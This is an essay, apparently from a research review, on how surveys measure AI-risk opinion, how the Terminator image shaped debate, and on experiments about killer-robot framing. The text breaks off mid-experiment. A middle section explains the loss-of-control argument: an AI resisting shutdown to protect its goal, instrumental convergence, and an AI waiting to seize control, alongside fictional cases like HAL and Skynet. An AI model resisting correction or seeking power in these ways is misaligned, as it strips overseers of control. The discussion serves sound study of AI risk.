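# How publics and elites in different countries see AI risk, and what the "Terminator" picture does to the debate

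## What the surveys measure and what a frame is

Research on public opinion about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is a young field, and its findings vary considerably by country. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) note that people in China and India are often more optimistic than people in the United States and Britain. Specialists and the general public also tend to fear different things. In much of the debate, people take their picture of the danger from science fiction, above all from the 1984 film *The Terminator*. Terminator framing means presenting AI risk through conscious, hostile, usually human-shaped machines that rise up against people, whether to warn of the risk or to ridicule it.

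Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Extinction risk covers only extinction. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or may soon cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation, fraud and job loss. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. It does not fit neatly under existential risk or immediate harm. Many accounts of AI-caused extinction include it as a step, but it can also be small and brief, as when a firm cannot halt a program that is emptying its accounts.

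### Four meanings of "concern"

Newspapers often report that some share of a country is "concerned about AI". Pollsters arrive at such figures by quite different routes.

One way to measure concern about AI is to ask people directly how worried they are. Interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) telephoned 1,397 US adults in March and asked how concerned they were about AI; 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned, 80% in total. This is prompted concern, the worry people report when the question names the danger. It is easy to express, and respondents can be concerned about any number of things at once.

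Estimated likelihood is a belief about what will happen, and people can hold it without much feeling. In the same sample, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of those in work were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. The reverse can happen with catastrophes. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in a hundred may still find it very worrying because of what is at stake. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. He is probably right if "risk" means any chance above zero, but the question he quotes measured concern, so the 73% figure does not show how large respondents thought the chance was.

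Pollsters can also ask people to weigh worry against hope. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. A person with strong hopes and equally strong fears would give the same answer as someone who feels little of either. Mixed feelings are fairly common. When Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately, 35% were excited and 80% were concerned. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both.

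Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people name or rank as important. Pollsters usually measure it with an open question. In July Gallup (2026), another American pollster, asked 1,200 adults "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. Gallup has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", rounded to zero, down from 1% in April. Some worry about AI may be counted under unemployment, but that category also got only 1%. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) extends the exercise to 107 countries, with about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each, as Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) explains. The leading answers in that survey were the economy, work,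 governance and safety.

These answers can be consistent with one another. Imagine a nurse who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI ends in catastrophe, finds that appalling, likes the software that writes up her notes, and struggles to pay her rent. When asked about AI risk, she says she is very concerned but rates catastrophe as unlikely. She picks "equally" on Pew's question, and tells Gallup that the country's main problem is the cost of living. A campaigner can truthfully quote her first answer and a sceptic her last. Neither answer necessarily predicts what she will do, as Dreksler and colleagues caution that what people think, what they feel and how they act do not translate directly into one another.

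### One public, several headlines

Roser, of the Oxford-linked publication Our World in Data, compared five US surveys in November 2026 to see how much wording changes the results. They came from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania. Pew interviewed 3,488 adults in June. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a study with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Quinnipiac also asks about harm and good but offers no middle answer. YouGov (2026), which Roser did not include, used another wording in March, asking what effects people expect AI to have on society.

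| Survey | What people judged | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | Harm and good to society | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University | Harm and good in their own daily lives | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| YouGov | Effects on society | 47% | 27% | 16% |

An editor could write three accurate headlines from these figures. On Pew's question, most Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. On Gallup's, most think AI does as much good as harm. On Quinnipiac's, a third expect more good than harm, nearly four times the share in Gallup's survey.

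Removing the middle answer raises both the positive and negative shares, and it seems to raise the positive share more. The negative share is 16 points higher in Quinnipiac's survey than in Gallup's, and the positive share is 25 points higher. People who choose "equal amounts" may therefore lean towards good when they have to pick a side. This comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys had different respondents, and Gallup asked about society in a web survey while Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives by telephone.

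The negative side still leads. Even if all of the 37% in the middle of Pew's question moved to the excited side, that side would reach only 46%, short of the negative side's 52%. Gallup's balance could be overturned more easily, but about four in five of its middle group would have to choose "more good", and the comparison with Quinnipiac suggests that nearer three in five would. Strong views are also more often negative. Roser reports that 17% in the Ipsos survey called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March about AI's effect on the United States over ten years, 42% expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one.

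Survey respondents still give more negative than positive answers to general questions about AI, but this pattern does not extend to every subject. On health care, Quinnipiac's respondents split almost evenly, with 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good, a gap within the margin of error. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and described their views of AI's risks and benefits as mixed.

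Changes in wording can also distort a trend. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Roser points out that in 2021 Pew used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. The change in wording probably matters little here, because the share jumped later, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023.

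### Who answers, and how pollsters add up countries

How a survey handles people without a view affects both its results and the trends drawn from them. Pew offers no "not sure" option on its question about concern and excitement, and only 1% left it blank, so some of the undecided presumably chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac recorded 11% with no opinion on whether AI will do more harm or good. Excluding them raises the share who expect more harm from 55% to 62%. Between April 2025 and March 2026, that share rose by 11 points in Quinnipiac's polls, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4. The other 7 points match a fall in the share with no opinion, so more of the shift may have come from Americans forming a view than from Americans changing one.

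Uncertainty also varies with the topic. In one survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 26% were not sure how AI would affect household utility costs, compared with 10% on another item. Comparisons between countries can be badly misleading for the same reason. Where many people have never heard of AI, the share who say they are worried may be low because few people had an opinion to give.

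Surveys also differ in how they choose their samples. Roser used only probability samples, for which pollsters pick people at random from telephone numbers or addresses. Most studies of AI opinion don't. Of 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, 39% online samples with quotas or other adjustments, and 43% online samples with neither. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, and the results can be badly wrong. Roser mentions an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a probability panel, it found 3%.

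In poorer countries where much of the population lacks a good internet connection, online panels consist largely of educated people in cities. Weighting the answers by age and sex does not make up for the absence of rural people who could not join, so a figure for "India" or "Nigeria" may describe an urban middle class. Dreksler and colleagues observe, mainly from Western studies, that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it. If that holds in poorer countries too, online polls will make the gap between a worried West and a hopeful Asia or Africa look wider than it is.

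Pollsters who survey many countries often summarize the results with a country median. They rank the countries by result and take the middle value, so each country counts once, whatever its population. If the shares of people who are worried in five countries are 20%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60%, the median is 35%. But if the country at 20% has a billion people and the others have ten million each, only about 21% of their combined population is worried. The median can also change when a pollster adds or drops countries.

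### Frames and those who supply them

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some of its features and so suggests what the problem is and what should be done. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), the most familiar account, lists four things a frame can do, though a given text need not do them all: define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. Entman describes the process as one of "selection and salience", where salience means how prominent a piece of information is within a text. The same word can also refer to how high an issue ranks among a country's problems.

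Suppose a bank installs an AI system to approve payments, work that two hundred clerks used to do. A union might describe the system as a threat to wages. The problem is then lost income, the cause is an employer who keeps the savings, and the judgment is that this is unfair. The natural remedies would be retraining, severance pay or a share of the gains. A security engineer might describe the same system as a threat to human control. The problem is then that the system moves money faster than anyone can check it, the cause is that managers gave it authority before testing whether staff could stop it, and the judgment is that this was reckless. The remedies are a working off switch, limits on what the system may approve, and tests before anyone installs the next one.

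Both descriptions can be accurate, but each remedy addresses only one of the problems. Generous severance pay doesn't make the system any easier to stop, and a perfectly obedient system still replaces two hundred clerks. Entman stresses that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes.

His chief evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the first programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, 22% chose it.

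The two accounts of the bank differ in content as well as wording, because each includes facts that the other omits. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar complain that researchers have stretched "framing" until it covers almost any kind of persuasion and explains little. This matters for survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different texts or images and compare their answers. If one group reads about wages and another about control, a difference in their answers shows that the texts had different effects, but it cannot by itself show whether the emphasis or the new information caused the difference.

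A survey question can also carry a frame. Entman cites research on AIDS in which a majority of Americans supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Drawing on the political scientist John Zaller, he also suggests that political elites largely control how issues are framed, so polls may partly reflect the elites' own framing. If an option wins 40%, 50% or 60% approval under three different frames, Entman sees little hope of establishing which figure is the public's real opinion, because citizens and elites would first have to agree on which frame was the most accurate and fair.

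Elites here are people with special knowledge of AI or power over it: researchers, company heads, officials and legislators. These groups have different interests and information, so a survey of machine-learning researchers is not evidence of what ministers think. There is also less evidence about elites than about the public. Dreksler and colleagues found that most studies of opinion on AI sample US adults in general, and few look at particular groups such as policymakers.

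## How the machine uprising became the stock picture of AI, 1921 to 2013

The story of a machine uprising is much older than *The Terminator*. In January 1921 a Czech company staged Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play about an island factory that makes artificial workers out of synthetic flesh and sells them by the hundred thousand. Čapek called them robots, from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) had already featured an inventor who loses control of a single creature.

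The first act is largely about labour costs. One Robot does the work of two and a half men and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, food included. The builder Alquist says every worker in the world will be unemployed. Domin, the general manager, agrees and promises that goods will soon cost almost nothing. Ten years later, American workmen have revolted against the Robots, governments have turned Robots into soldiers, and births have stopped. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and the governments want more Robots for their armies. The Robots then issue an order to kill all mankind, sparing only Alquist because he works with his hands.

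In Čapek's play, the robots' commercial success leads to both lost jobs and human extinction. People who discuss AI today often treat these as competing messages.

His characters argue about who is to blame. Dr Gall, who runs the experimental department, confesses that he secretly made a few hundred Robots more human, and that they became aware of their superiority and came to hate people. He did it because Domin's wife, Helena, hoped that Robots with something like a soul would hate people less. Busman, the business manager, thinks this hardly matters, since there was only one altered Robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the sheer number of Robots, which were made to meet demand. Alquist blames the pursuit of profit. The stock picture of the uprising owes most to Gall's account, in which machines become conscious and turn on people, though the other two explanations don't require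 conscious machines.

The American writer Isaac Asimov tried to avoid this plot. He called the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex", and in 1942 he gave his fictional robots three laws. A robot must not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. *AI and science fiction*, a chapter of a master's thesis that draws on the scholar Luke Goode, nonetheless counts Asimov's novels among the works that reinforced that fear.

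The laws work better as a source of plots than as engineering. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias quotes a common objection that a robot strictly applying the first law would interfere constantly to prevent even tiny risks of minor harm. Applying the law more loosely would require human judgment that nobody knows how to program. Yglesias adds that countries in military competition will want machines that can kill.

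### Skynet and the Cold War

In the 1960s, the dangerous machines of fiction became computers without bodies. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States hands its entire defence, including its nuclear weapons, to a computer, which joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and makes humanity choose between surrender and annihilation. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spacecraft, turns on the crew when they discuss shutting it down, because it judges that this would endanger the mission. The BBC's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears* (2024) cites the historian Daniel Crevier's distinction between HAL, a badly programmed computer that goes wrong, and Colossus, which becomes a new, god-like form of life.

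In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager hacks into a military supercomputer and nearly starts a third world war. Early in the film, officials take officers out of the missile silos because too many of them failed to turn their launch keys in a drill. The film added the idea that a machine could cause a catastrophe by mistake, without bearing anyone ill will.

In *The Terminator*, James Cameron combined the disembodied computer and the killer robot in one story. The United States has entrusted its defence to Skynet, a computer network that starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. The survivors fight its robot army for decades, and by 2029, under John Connor, they are close to victory. Skynet sends a robot assassin with human skin, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother, Sarah, before she becomes pregnant with him. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to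 protect her. Most of the film follows the assassin's pursuit of Sarah. Cameron called it "a science-fiction slasher film", and as the BBC notes, the characters say the word "Skynet" only twice. The film cost $6.4 million and took $78.4 million.

Reese says the defence computers that started the war were new, connected to everything and trusted to run it all. Then the system "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and decided on extermination in a microsecond. His account recognisably reflects fears about nuclear command. A warning system exists to identify threats, and because a missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour, every human check uses up time that commanders may not have. Reese describes what could happen if they removed those checks and the computer then misjudged who was an enemy.

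The 1991 sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, gives dates and a somewhat different motive. Skynet goes into service on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic decisions from people. On 29 August it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. It responds by firing missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in America. Three billion people die within a day. Skynet uses weapons the two governments have already built and set up so that an attack by one brings a counterattack from the other. The Cold War was ending by 1991, and John Connor asks why Skynet would attack Russia when the Russians are now friends, but both countries still had their missiles.

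The film clearly reflects its period, even without the more speculative links. The BBC suggests that the name Skynet may allude to "Star Wars", the plan for a shield of space-based lasers that President Reagan announced in March 1983. The BBC also says that Cameron wrote the screenplay in 1982, so the name could allude to the plan only if Cameron chose or kept it after the announcement.

### What the argument for loss of control needs

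The technical argument starts from two premises, which the pseudonymous writer skluug states simply in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum: people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals.

Such a system might also resist correction. Suppose a company instructs an AI system to keep a power grid running without interruption. Engineers later notice that it is cutting off hospitals to protect the rest of the network, and they decide to shut it down. If the system is capable enough, it can predict that a shutdown would cause interruptions, so it has a reason to prevent one, even without a separate wish to survive. Much the same is true for almost any goal, since a system is unlikely to achieve its goal after someone has switched it off or reprogrammed it. Systems with very different goals therefore have reason to adopt the same means, such as staying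 in operation and gaining resources, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

| Feature | In the first two *Terminator* films | In the argument for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Great capability | Skynet runs US defence and learns fast | Needed |
| A goal people did not intend | Skynet treats all people as threats | Needed |
| Resistance to correction | Skynet attacks when operators try to switch it off | Needed |
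| Consciousness | Skynet becomes "self-aware" | Not needed |
| Hatred | Absent from the characters' explanations | Not needed |
| Human-shaped bodies | Robot assassins | Not needed |
| Open war | Decades of fighting | Possible, but not needed |
| Heroes who win | The resistance is close to victory | Not needed |

Critics of the Terminator comparison often wrongly assume that Skynet hates people. skluug quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who rejected the comparison because she found it ridiculous to imagine robots developing "a deep loathing for humanity". A researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, writing in Stuff (2024), contrasts today's military robots with a Skynet that hates us. But neither of the first two films gives hatred as Skynet's motive. In the first it classes people as a threat, and in the second it responds to an attempt to shut it down. Čapek's Robots do hate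 people, as Gall says on stage. The Terminator framing, with its conscious and hostile machines, therefore fits *R.U.R.* better than it fits Skynet.

The BBC sees a contradiction between the two films. In the first, Skynet overinterprets its programming, which is close to the careless design that the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns about. In the second, it acts out of self-interest, like a rebel. But the two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a system that is only carrying out instructions also has a reason to avoid shutdown. Yglesias assumes that somebody had told Skynet to eliminate threats. That is a natural guess about a defence network, but the lines he quotes include no such instruction and don't show what goal Skynet is trying to protect in the second film.

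"Self-aware" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a system represents its own situation well enough to predict what will happen if someone switches it off, or that it has feelings. The argument requires only the first. Few people suppose that a chess program minds losing, even though it defends its king.

Bodies matter even less. Yglesias points out that the risk in these films comes entirely from a missile launch that happens offscreen, not from Schwarzenegger's android, which takes up most of the screen time. He criticises an older BBC article that reassured readers partly on the ground that AI could play board games but was a long way from controlling a body. He replies that a computer can obviously fire a missile, so the question is whether one could become as generally capable as Skynet, and as quickly. I think he is right to locate the disagreement there. Someone who believes that no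 AI system will ever be able to outmanoeuvre the people in charge of it has no reason to accept the rest of the argument.

The films differ most from the argument for AI risk in how they depict war. skluug concedes that people and machines in the films fight on roughly equal terms, and that the machines never do anything very clever. A system far more capable than people would have little reason to start a fight it might lose, and could wait until nobody was able to stop it. That doesn't make violence unlikely. The Vox article "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier" took the AI researcher Paul Christiano to mean that machines would gain influence by persuading people. According to skluug, Christiano replied that he counted control of the military as a central example of influence.

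In both the film and the argument, people give the system authority before they know how it will behave, and by the time they find out, switching it off has become dangerous. Yglesias also says the third film, *Rise of the Machines*, shows why prevention is hard. Sarah Connor's sabotage in the second film only delays Skynet, and he argues that real armies would likewise rebuild such a program for fear of falling behind Russia or China. The governments in Čapek's play keep ordering Robots for a similar reason.

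### Why this picture spread

A program that screens loan applications looks like any other program, but a metal skull with red eyes is recognisable at a glance. *AI and science fiction* makes the broader point that films supply images that invisible algorithms cannot. It also cites a 2019 report of a survey by the Allensbach Institute, a German pollster, in which 76% of Germans aged 16 and over named the Terminator when asked which AI machines they knew from films, books or comics. The figure measures familiarity, and people can know the character without expecting such machines to exist. Repetition must have helped, since Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) counts six films and a television series. By 2013 the roboticist Ronald Arkin could call a cautionary talk *How NOT to build a Terminator* and expect his audience to understand the reference.

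Film-makers also need a villain and a fight that the hero might win. Skynet is very powerful but cannot move, so Cameron gave it an assassin who can chase people through Los Angeles. A faulty objective in a data centre would be much harder to film, and if Skynet had killed everyone in the first hour, there would have been no resistance to build the films around.

Vivid cases are also easy to remember. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Drezner applies this to AI in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. He argues that experts and laypeople turn to fiction because history offers few examples of a new technology that threatened to end the world, and he is surprised that they don't do it more often. His account is plausible, but he doesn't test it. The atomic bomb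 is one real example, and the Terminator films depend on it.

### Does a film make its scenario less likely?

Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make a good story, because those feel familiar. He called this the good-story bias. His example of a neglected scenario was sudden human extinction, without warning and with no other civilisation to take over. He wrote that this might be much more probable than a war in which heroes repel robot warriors, but that it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

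Bostrom advised readers to move some of their belief from the dramatic scenarios to the dull ones, and thought this might raise their estimate of existential risk, though others sometimes take the same point as a reason to worry less about AI. As an invented example, suppose a person gives a 4% chance to a robot war that humanity survives and recovers from, and 1% to a quiet takeover that ends in extinction. After reading Bostrom, she changes these to 2% and 3%. Her estimate of existential risk has tripled, although she still puts the total chance of an AI disaster at 5%.

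Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, made a broader complaint in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. He argues first that a storyteller cannot write "I don't know". A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details, and each detail makes the whole story less likely. If a plot has ten independent details, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

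The second point is that a discussion that starts from a film's scenario skips most of the evidence needed to single out that scenario. Yudkowsky measures this evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking out one future from 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ones takes 100 bits, and after 98 bits only four are left. Someone who opens by asking whether AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped the first 98 bits and wants to argue about the last two. The question also draws attention to who would win and away from the many kinds of mind people might build.

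Yudkowsky worries that audiences treat the film as though it were a historical precedent, even though they don't believe it. Nobody, he notes, hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997. In his words: "The movie is not believed, but it is available." He admits to a similar mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

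Neither author measured how films affect beliefs. Bostrom's argument begins with "suppose", and he called the research on risk perception messy. Yudkowsky relied partly on experiments in which a briefly shown word influenced people's estimates, a line of research in which psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known results. Their logical points don't depend on those experiments, however, and one can check them with Bayes' rule:

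odds after seeing the film = odds before × (chance of such a film if the scenario will happen ÷ chance of such a film if it will not)

Cameron could not know the future, so he would presumably have made the same film whether or not a real Skynet was coming. The two chances in the brackets are then about equal, so their ratio is about 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio could rise slightly above 1 if a film-maker drew on expert knowledge, as Kubrick did when he hired the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as a consultant for *2001*. It is hard to see why it would fall much below 1.

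So a film is almost no evidence for or against a machine uprising. Bostrom's correction applies to people who got their estimates from films. People who reached similar estimates through the technical argument don't need that correction, although the argument may still be wrong for other reasons. The film's full plot is less likely than its outline, because it also requires a cyborg assassin, a time machine and a war that ends in 2029. The technical argument requires only a capable system with the wrong goal that people can't correct.

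Asteroids are a useful comparison. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who recalls that two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, drew wide attention at about the time asteroid monitoring was winning political support. A comet striking Jupiter had also been in the news, so it is hard to say how much the films contributed. Both films came out in 1998, and they did not change the likelihood of an asteroid hitting the Earth.

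## The Terminator in the press and in arms talks, 2014 to 2022

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called AI humanity's biggest existential threat and suggested that governments should regulate it. Two months later the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, because it could redesign itself ever faster while people evolve slowly. Neither warning depended on AI having a robot body. Musk compared AI researchers to a man who summons a demon and is sure he can control it, a story much older than cinema.

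Editors often used the film anyway. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) cites research suggesting that the media often illustrate AI with menacing machines from popular films and television. skluug quotes a 2018 conversation in which Yudkowsky complained to the podcaster Sam Harris that journalists put a picture of the Terminator on every article about AI. He was exaggerating, but his complaint shows that even someone who wanted people to heed the warnings objected to the picture.

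### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examines how New York Times coverage of AI changed between January 1986 and the spring of 2016. From more than three million articles, Fast and Horvitz picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how closely the paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked any hopes or concerns it expressed.

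Coverage rose sharply from late 2009. The share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI was more than four times as high in 2016 as in 2009, according to Fast's HackerNoon post, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s, and worry about jobs also grew.

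The surge in coverage therefore began about five years before Musk and Hawking spoke. Fast and Horvitz mention progress in neural networks and a 2009 front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, but they don't claim to know the cause. At the meeting, computer scientists discussed whether to limit some research, and Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind it. Musk's and Hawking's warnings may have added to a trend that specialists had already helped to start.

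The figures on loss of control rest on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, 81% of the ticked paragraphs expressed it. If the same held for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 would be mistakes. But they found a similar rise between 2010 and 2015 in posts on the discussion site Reddit, using a program trained on the newspaper paragraphs, so the trend was probably not limited to one newspaper.

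It is harder to say how much of this had to do with films. Fast and Horvitz gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples of loss of control, but an article could fall into that category without mentioning either. The keyword "science fiction" was most closely associated with AI articles in the early 1990s, when *Terminator 2* came out, but the workers noted AI's role in fiction more often over time.

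### The campaign against killer robots

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The campaign group Human Rights Watch called such weapons "killer robots" in the title of a 2012 report. In 2013 it helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which calls for a treaty against them.

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against killer robots and attended their events. Her references show that campaigners and reporters borrowed freely from films. When governments discussed these weapons at the United Nations in May 2014, the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations". Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, had published a piece called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" that February.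 The talks had not produced a treaty by 2022.

American defence officials used the same picture for a different purpose. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" (Reynolds, 2023, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). He asked how anyone would know what was in the mind of an armed machine that could decide to kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad.

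Campaigners and officials both described machines that kill on their own initiative, but that picture can be used to argue either for banning such machines or for building them before a rival does. Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators encourages countries to build them, because no side wants to be without them.

He also thinks the image hides military AI that is already in use. The software company Palantir claimed that its products were informing targeting decisions in Ukraine, and the Pentagon's Project Maven uses AI to analyse data. A treaty against fully autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover such software, because a person may still approve every strike.

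### Young and Carpenter's "yes and no"

Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, reported that soldiers, veterans and people with family in the forces opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most strongly. Carpenter also tested whether the language of science fiction changes opinion by varying the name of the campaign in a survey question. Support was the same whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had, although the phrase did seem to affect press coverage.

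She and her colleague Kevin Young then ran a fuller experiment, published in International Studies Quarterly in 2018. They summarised it on the political science site Good Authority in reply to Ed Finn, who had argued in the New York Times that it is dangerous to think about AI through stories about rogue machines.

Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They varied whether questions called autonomous weapons "killer robots", to see whether the name made people more hostile. They also varied the order of the questions. Half the sample was shown a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and said which they had seen before giving their views on the weapons. The other half answered the questions about weapons first. Asking about the films first was a way to bring them to mind, which psychologists call priming.

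The list also showed how much science fiction each person had watched. Young and Carpenter could not assign that at random, because people had chosen what to watch years before.

Neither the name nor the order made a significant difference across the whole sample. But people who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the heaviest viewers were even more opposed if they had gone through the list of films first. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

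The "no" is the firmer of the two results, but with about 500 people in each half, the comparison could easily have missed a shift of three or four percentage points. The link with viewing habits is harder to interpret, because people who already distrust military technology may enjoy films in which it goes wrong. The priming result partly avoids this problem, since the fans who saw the list first were chosen at random. But it comes from a small group, and the summary gives no effect sizes.

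Everyone in the sample also already knew the idea of killer robots, and the first *Terminator* film was more than thirty years old. Mentioning killer robots in a question can therefore test only the effect of one more reminder. If the films had already frightened everyone equally, the two halves of the sample would still have given the same answers.

The Estonian research centre ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who wonders whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. A survey of Americans who grew up with the films can't settle that question. Young and Carpenter believe the fear comes mainly from the weapons themselves. Opposition among serving troops makes this more plausible, because troops have sources of knowledge about weapons other than films.

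### The experts' complaint

Many academics are nonetheless convinced that the dominant stories mislead people. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling held online interviews in the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars from computing, literature, media studies and other fields. They asked the scholars which stories about AI were most common, who told them, how they differed from reality and which were missing.

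The scholars described stories about AI as extreme. In the optimistic ones AI solves every problem or has almost magical powers, and in the frightening ones it surpasses and overthrows humanity or threatens people's livelihoods and safety. The film they named most often was *The Terminator*, followed by *2001*. One interviewee expected the future to look more like Google than like *The Terminator*. Another, a computer scientist, suggested replacing "AI" with "software" in any story to see whether it still made sense.

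Several interviewees objected that science fiction tends to leave out the programmers and operators, so the story becomes people against machines and nobody asks who built the system or profits from it. Others objected that the storytellers are mostly white men, and that technology companies exaggerate what their products can do because it helps sell them. The interviewees also felt that talk of superintelligence takes attention away from more pressing matters, a criticism that became much more prominent in 2023.

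These interviews are good evidence of what a group of scholars disliked, but weak evidence about the public, because the interviewees were describing what they thought other people had absorbed. Chubb and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that they did not study the stories themselves. Some of the interviewees' confidence is also out of date. One called the threats to jobs and to human survival "completely untrue, broadly", because no AI system could do anything like what most humans can do. That was two years before general-purpose chatbots came into wide use, and the premise is no longer safe.

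The scholars blamed the media, among others, for swinging between doom and salvation. The newspaper data don't quite fit that complaint, because the New York Times had leaned towards optimism for thirty years. But a newspaper can print hopeful articles about medicine and still illustrate a story on superintelligence with a metal skull.

Bode et al. (2024) note in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers have catalogued stories about intelligent machines far more often than they have tested whether these stories influence anyone. Most of the relevant opinion studies cover only one country.

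### Testing the picture and the wording

Bingaman and colleagues tested the Terminator image in March 2020 by showing 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI, with randomly assigned texts and pictures. The hopeful text said that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. The frightening one said that it "could spell the end of humanity". Some people got both texts and some got neither. One group saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants; another saw two friendly household robots; a third saw a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film; and a fourth saw no pictures.

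Everyone then rated their support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the scores on the ban question and averaged all three on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is neutral.

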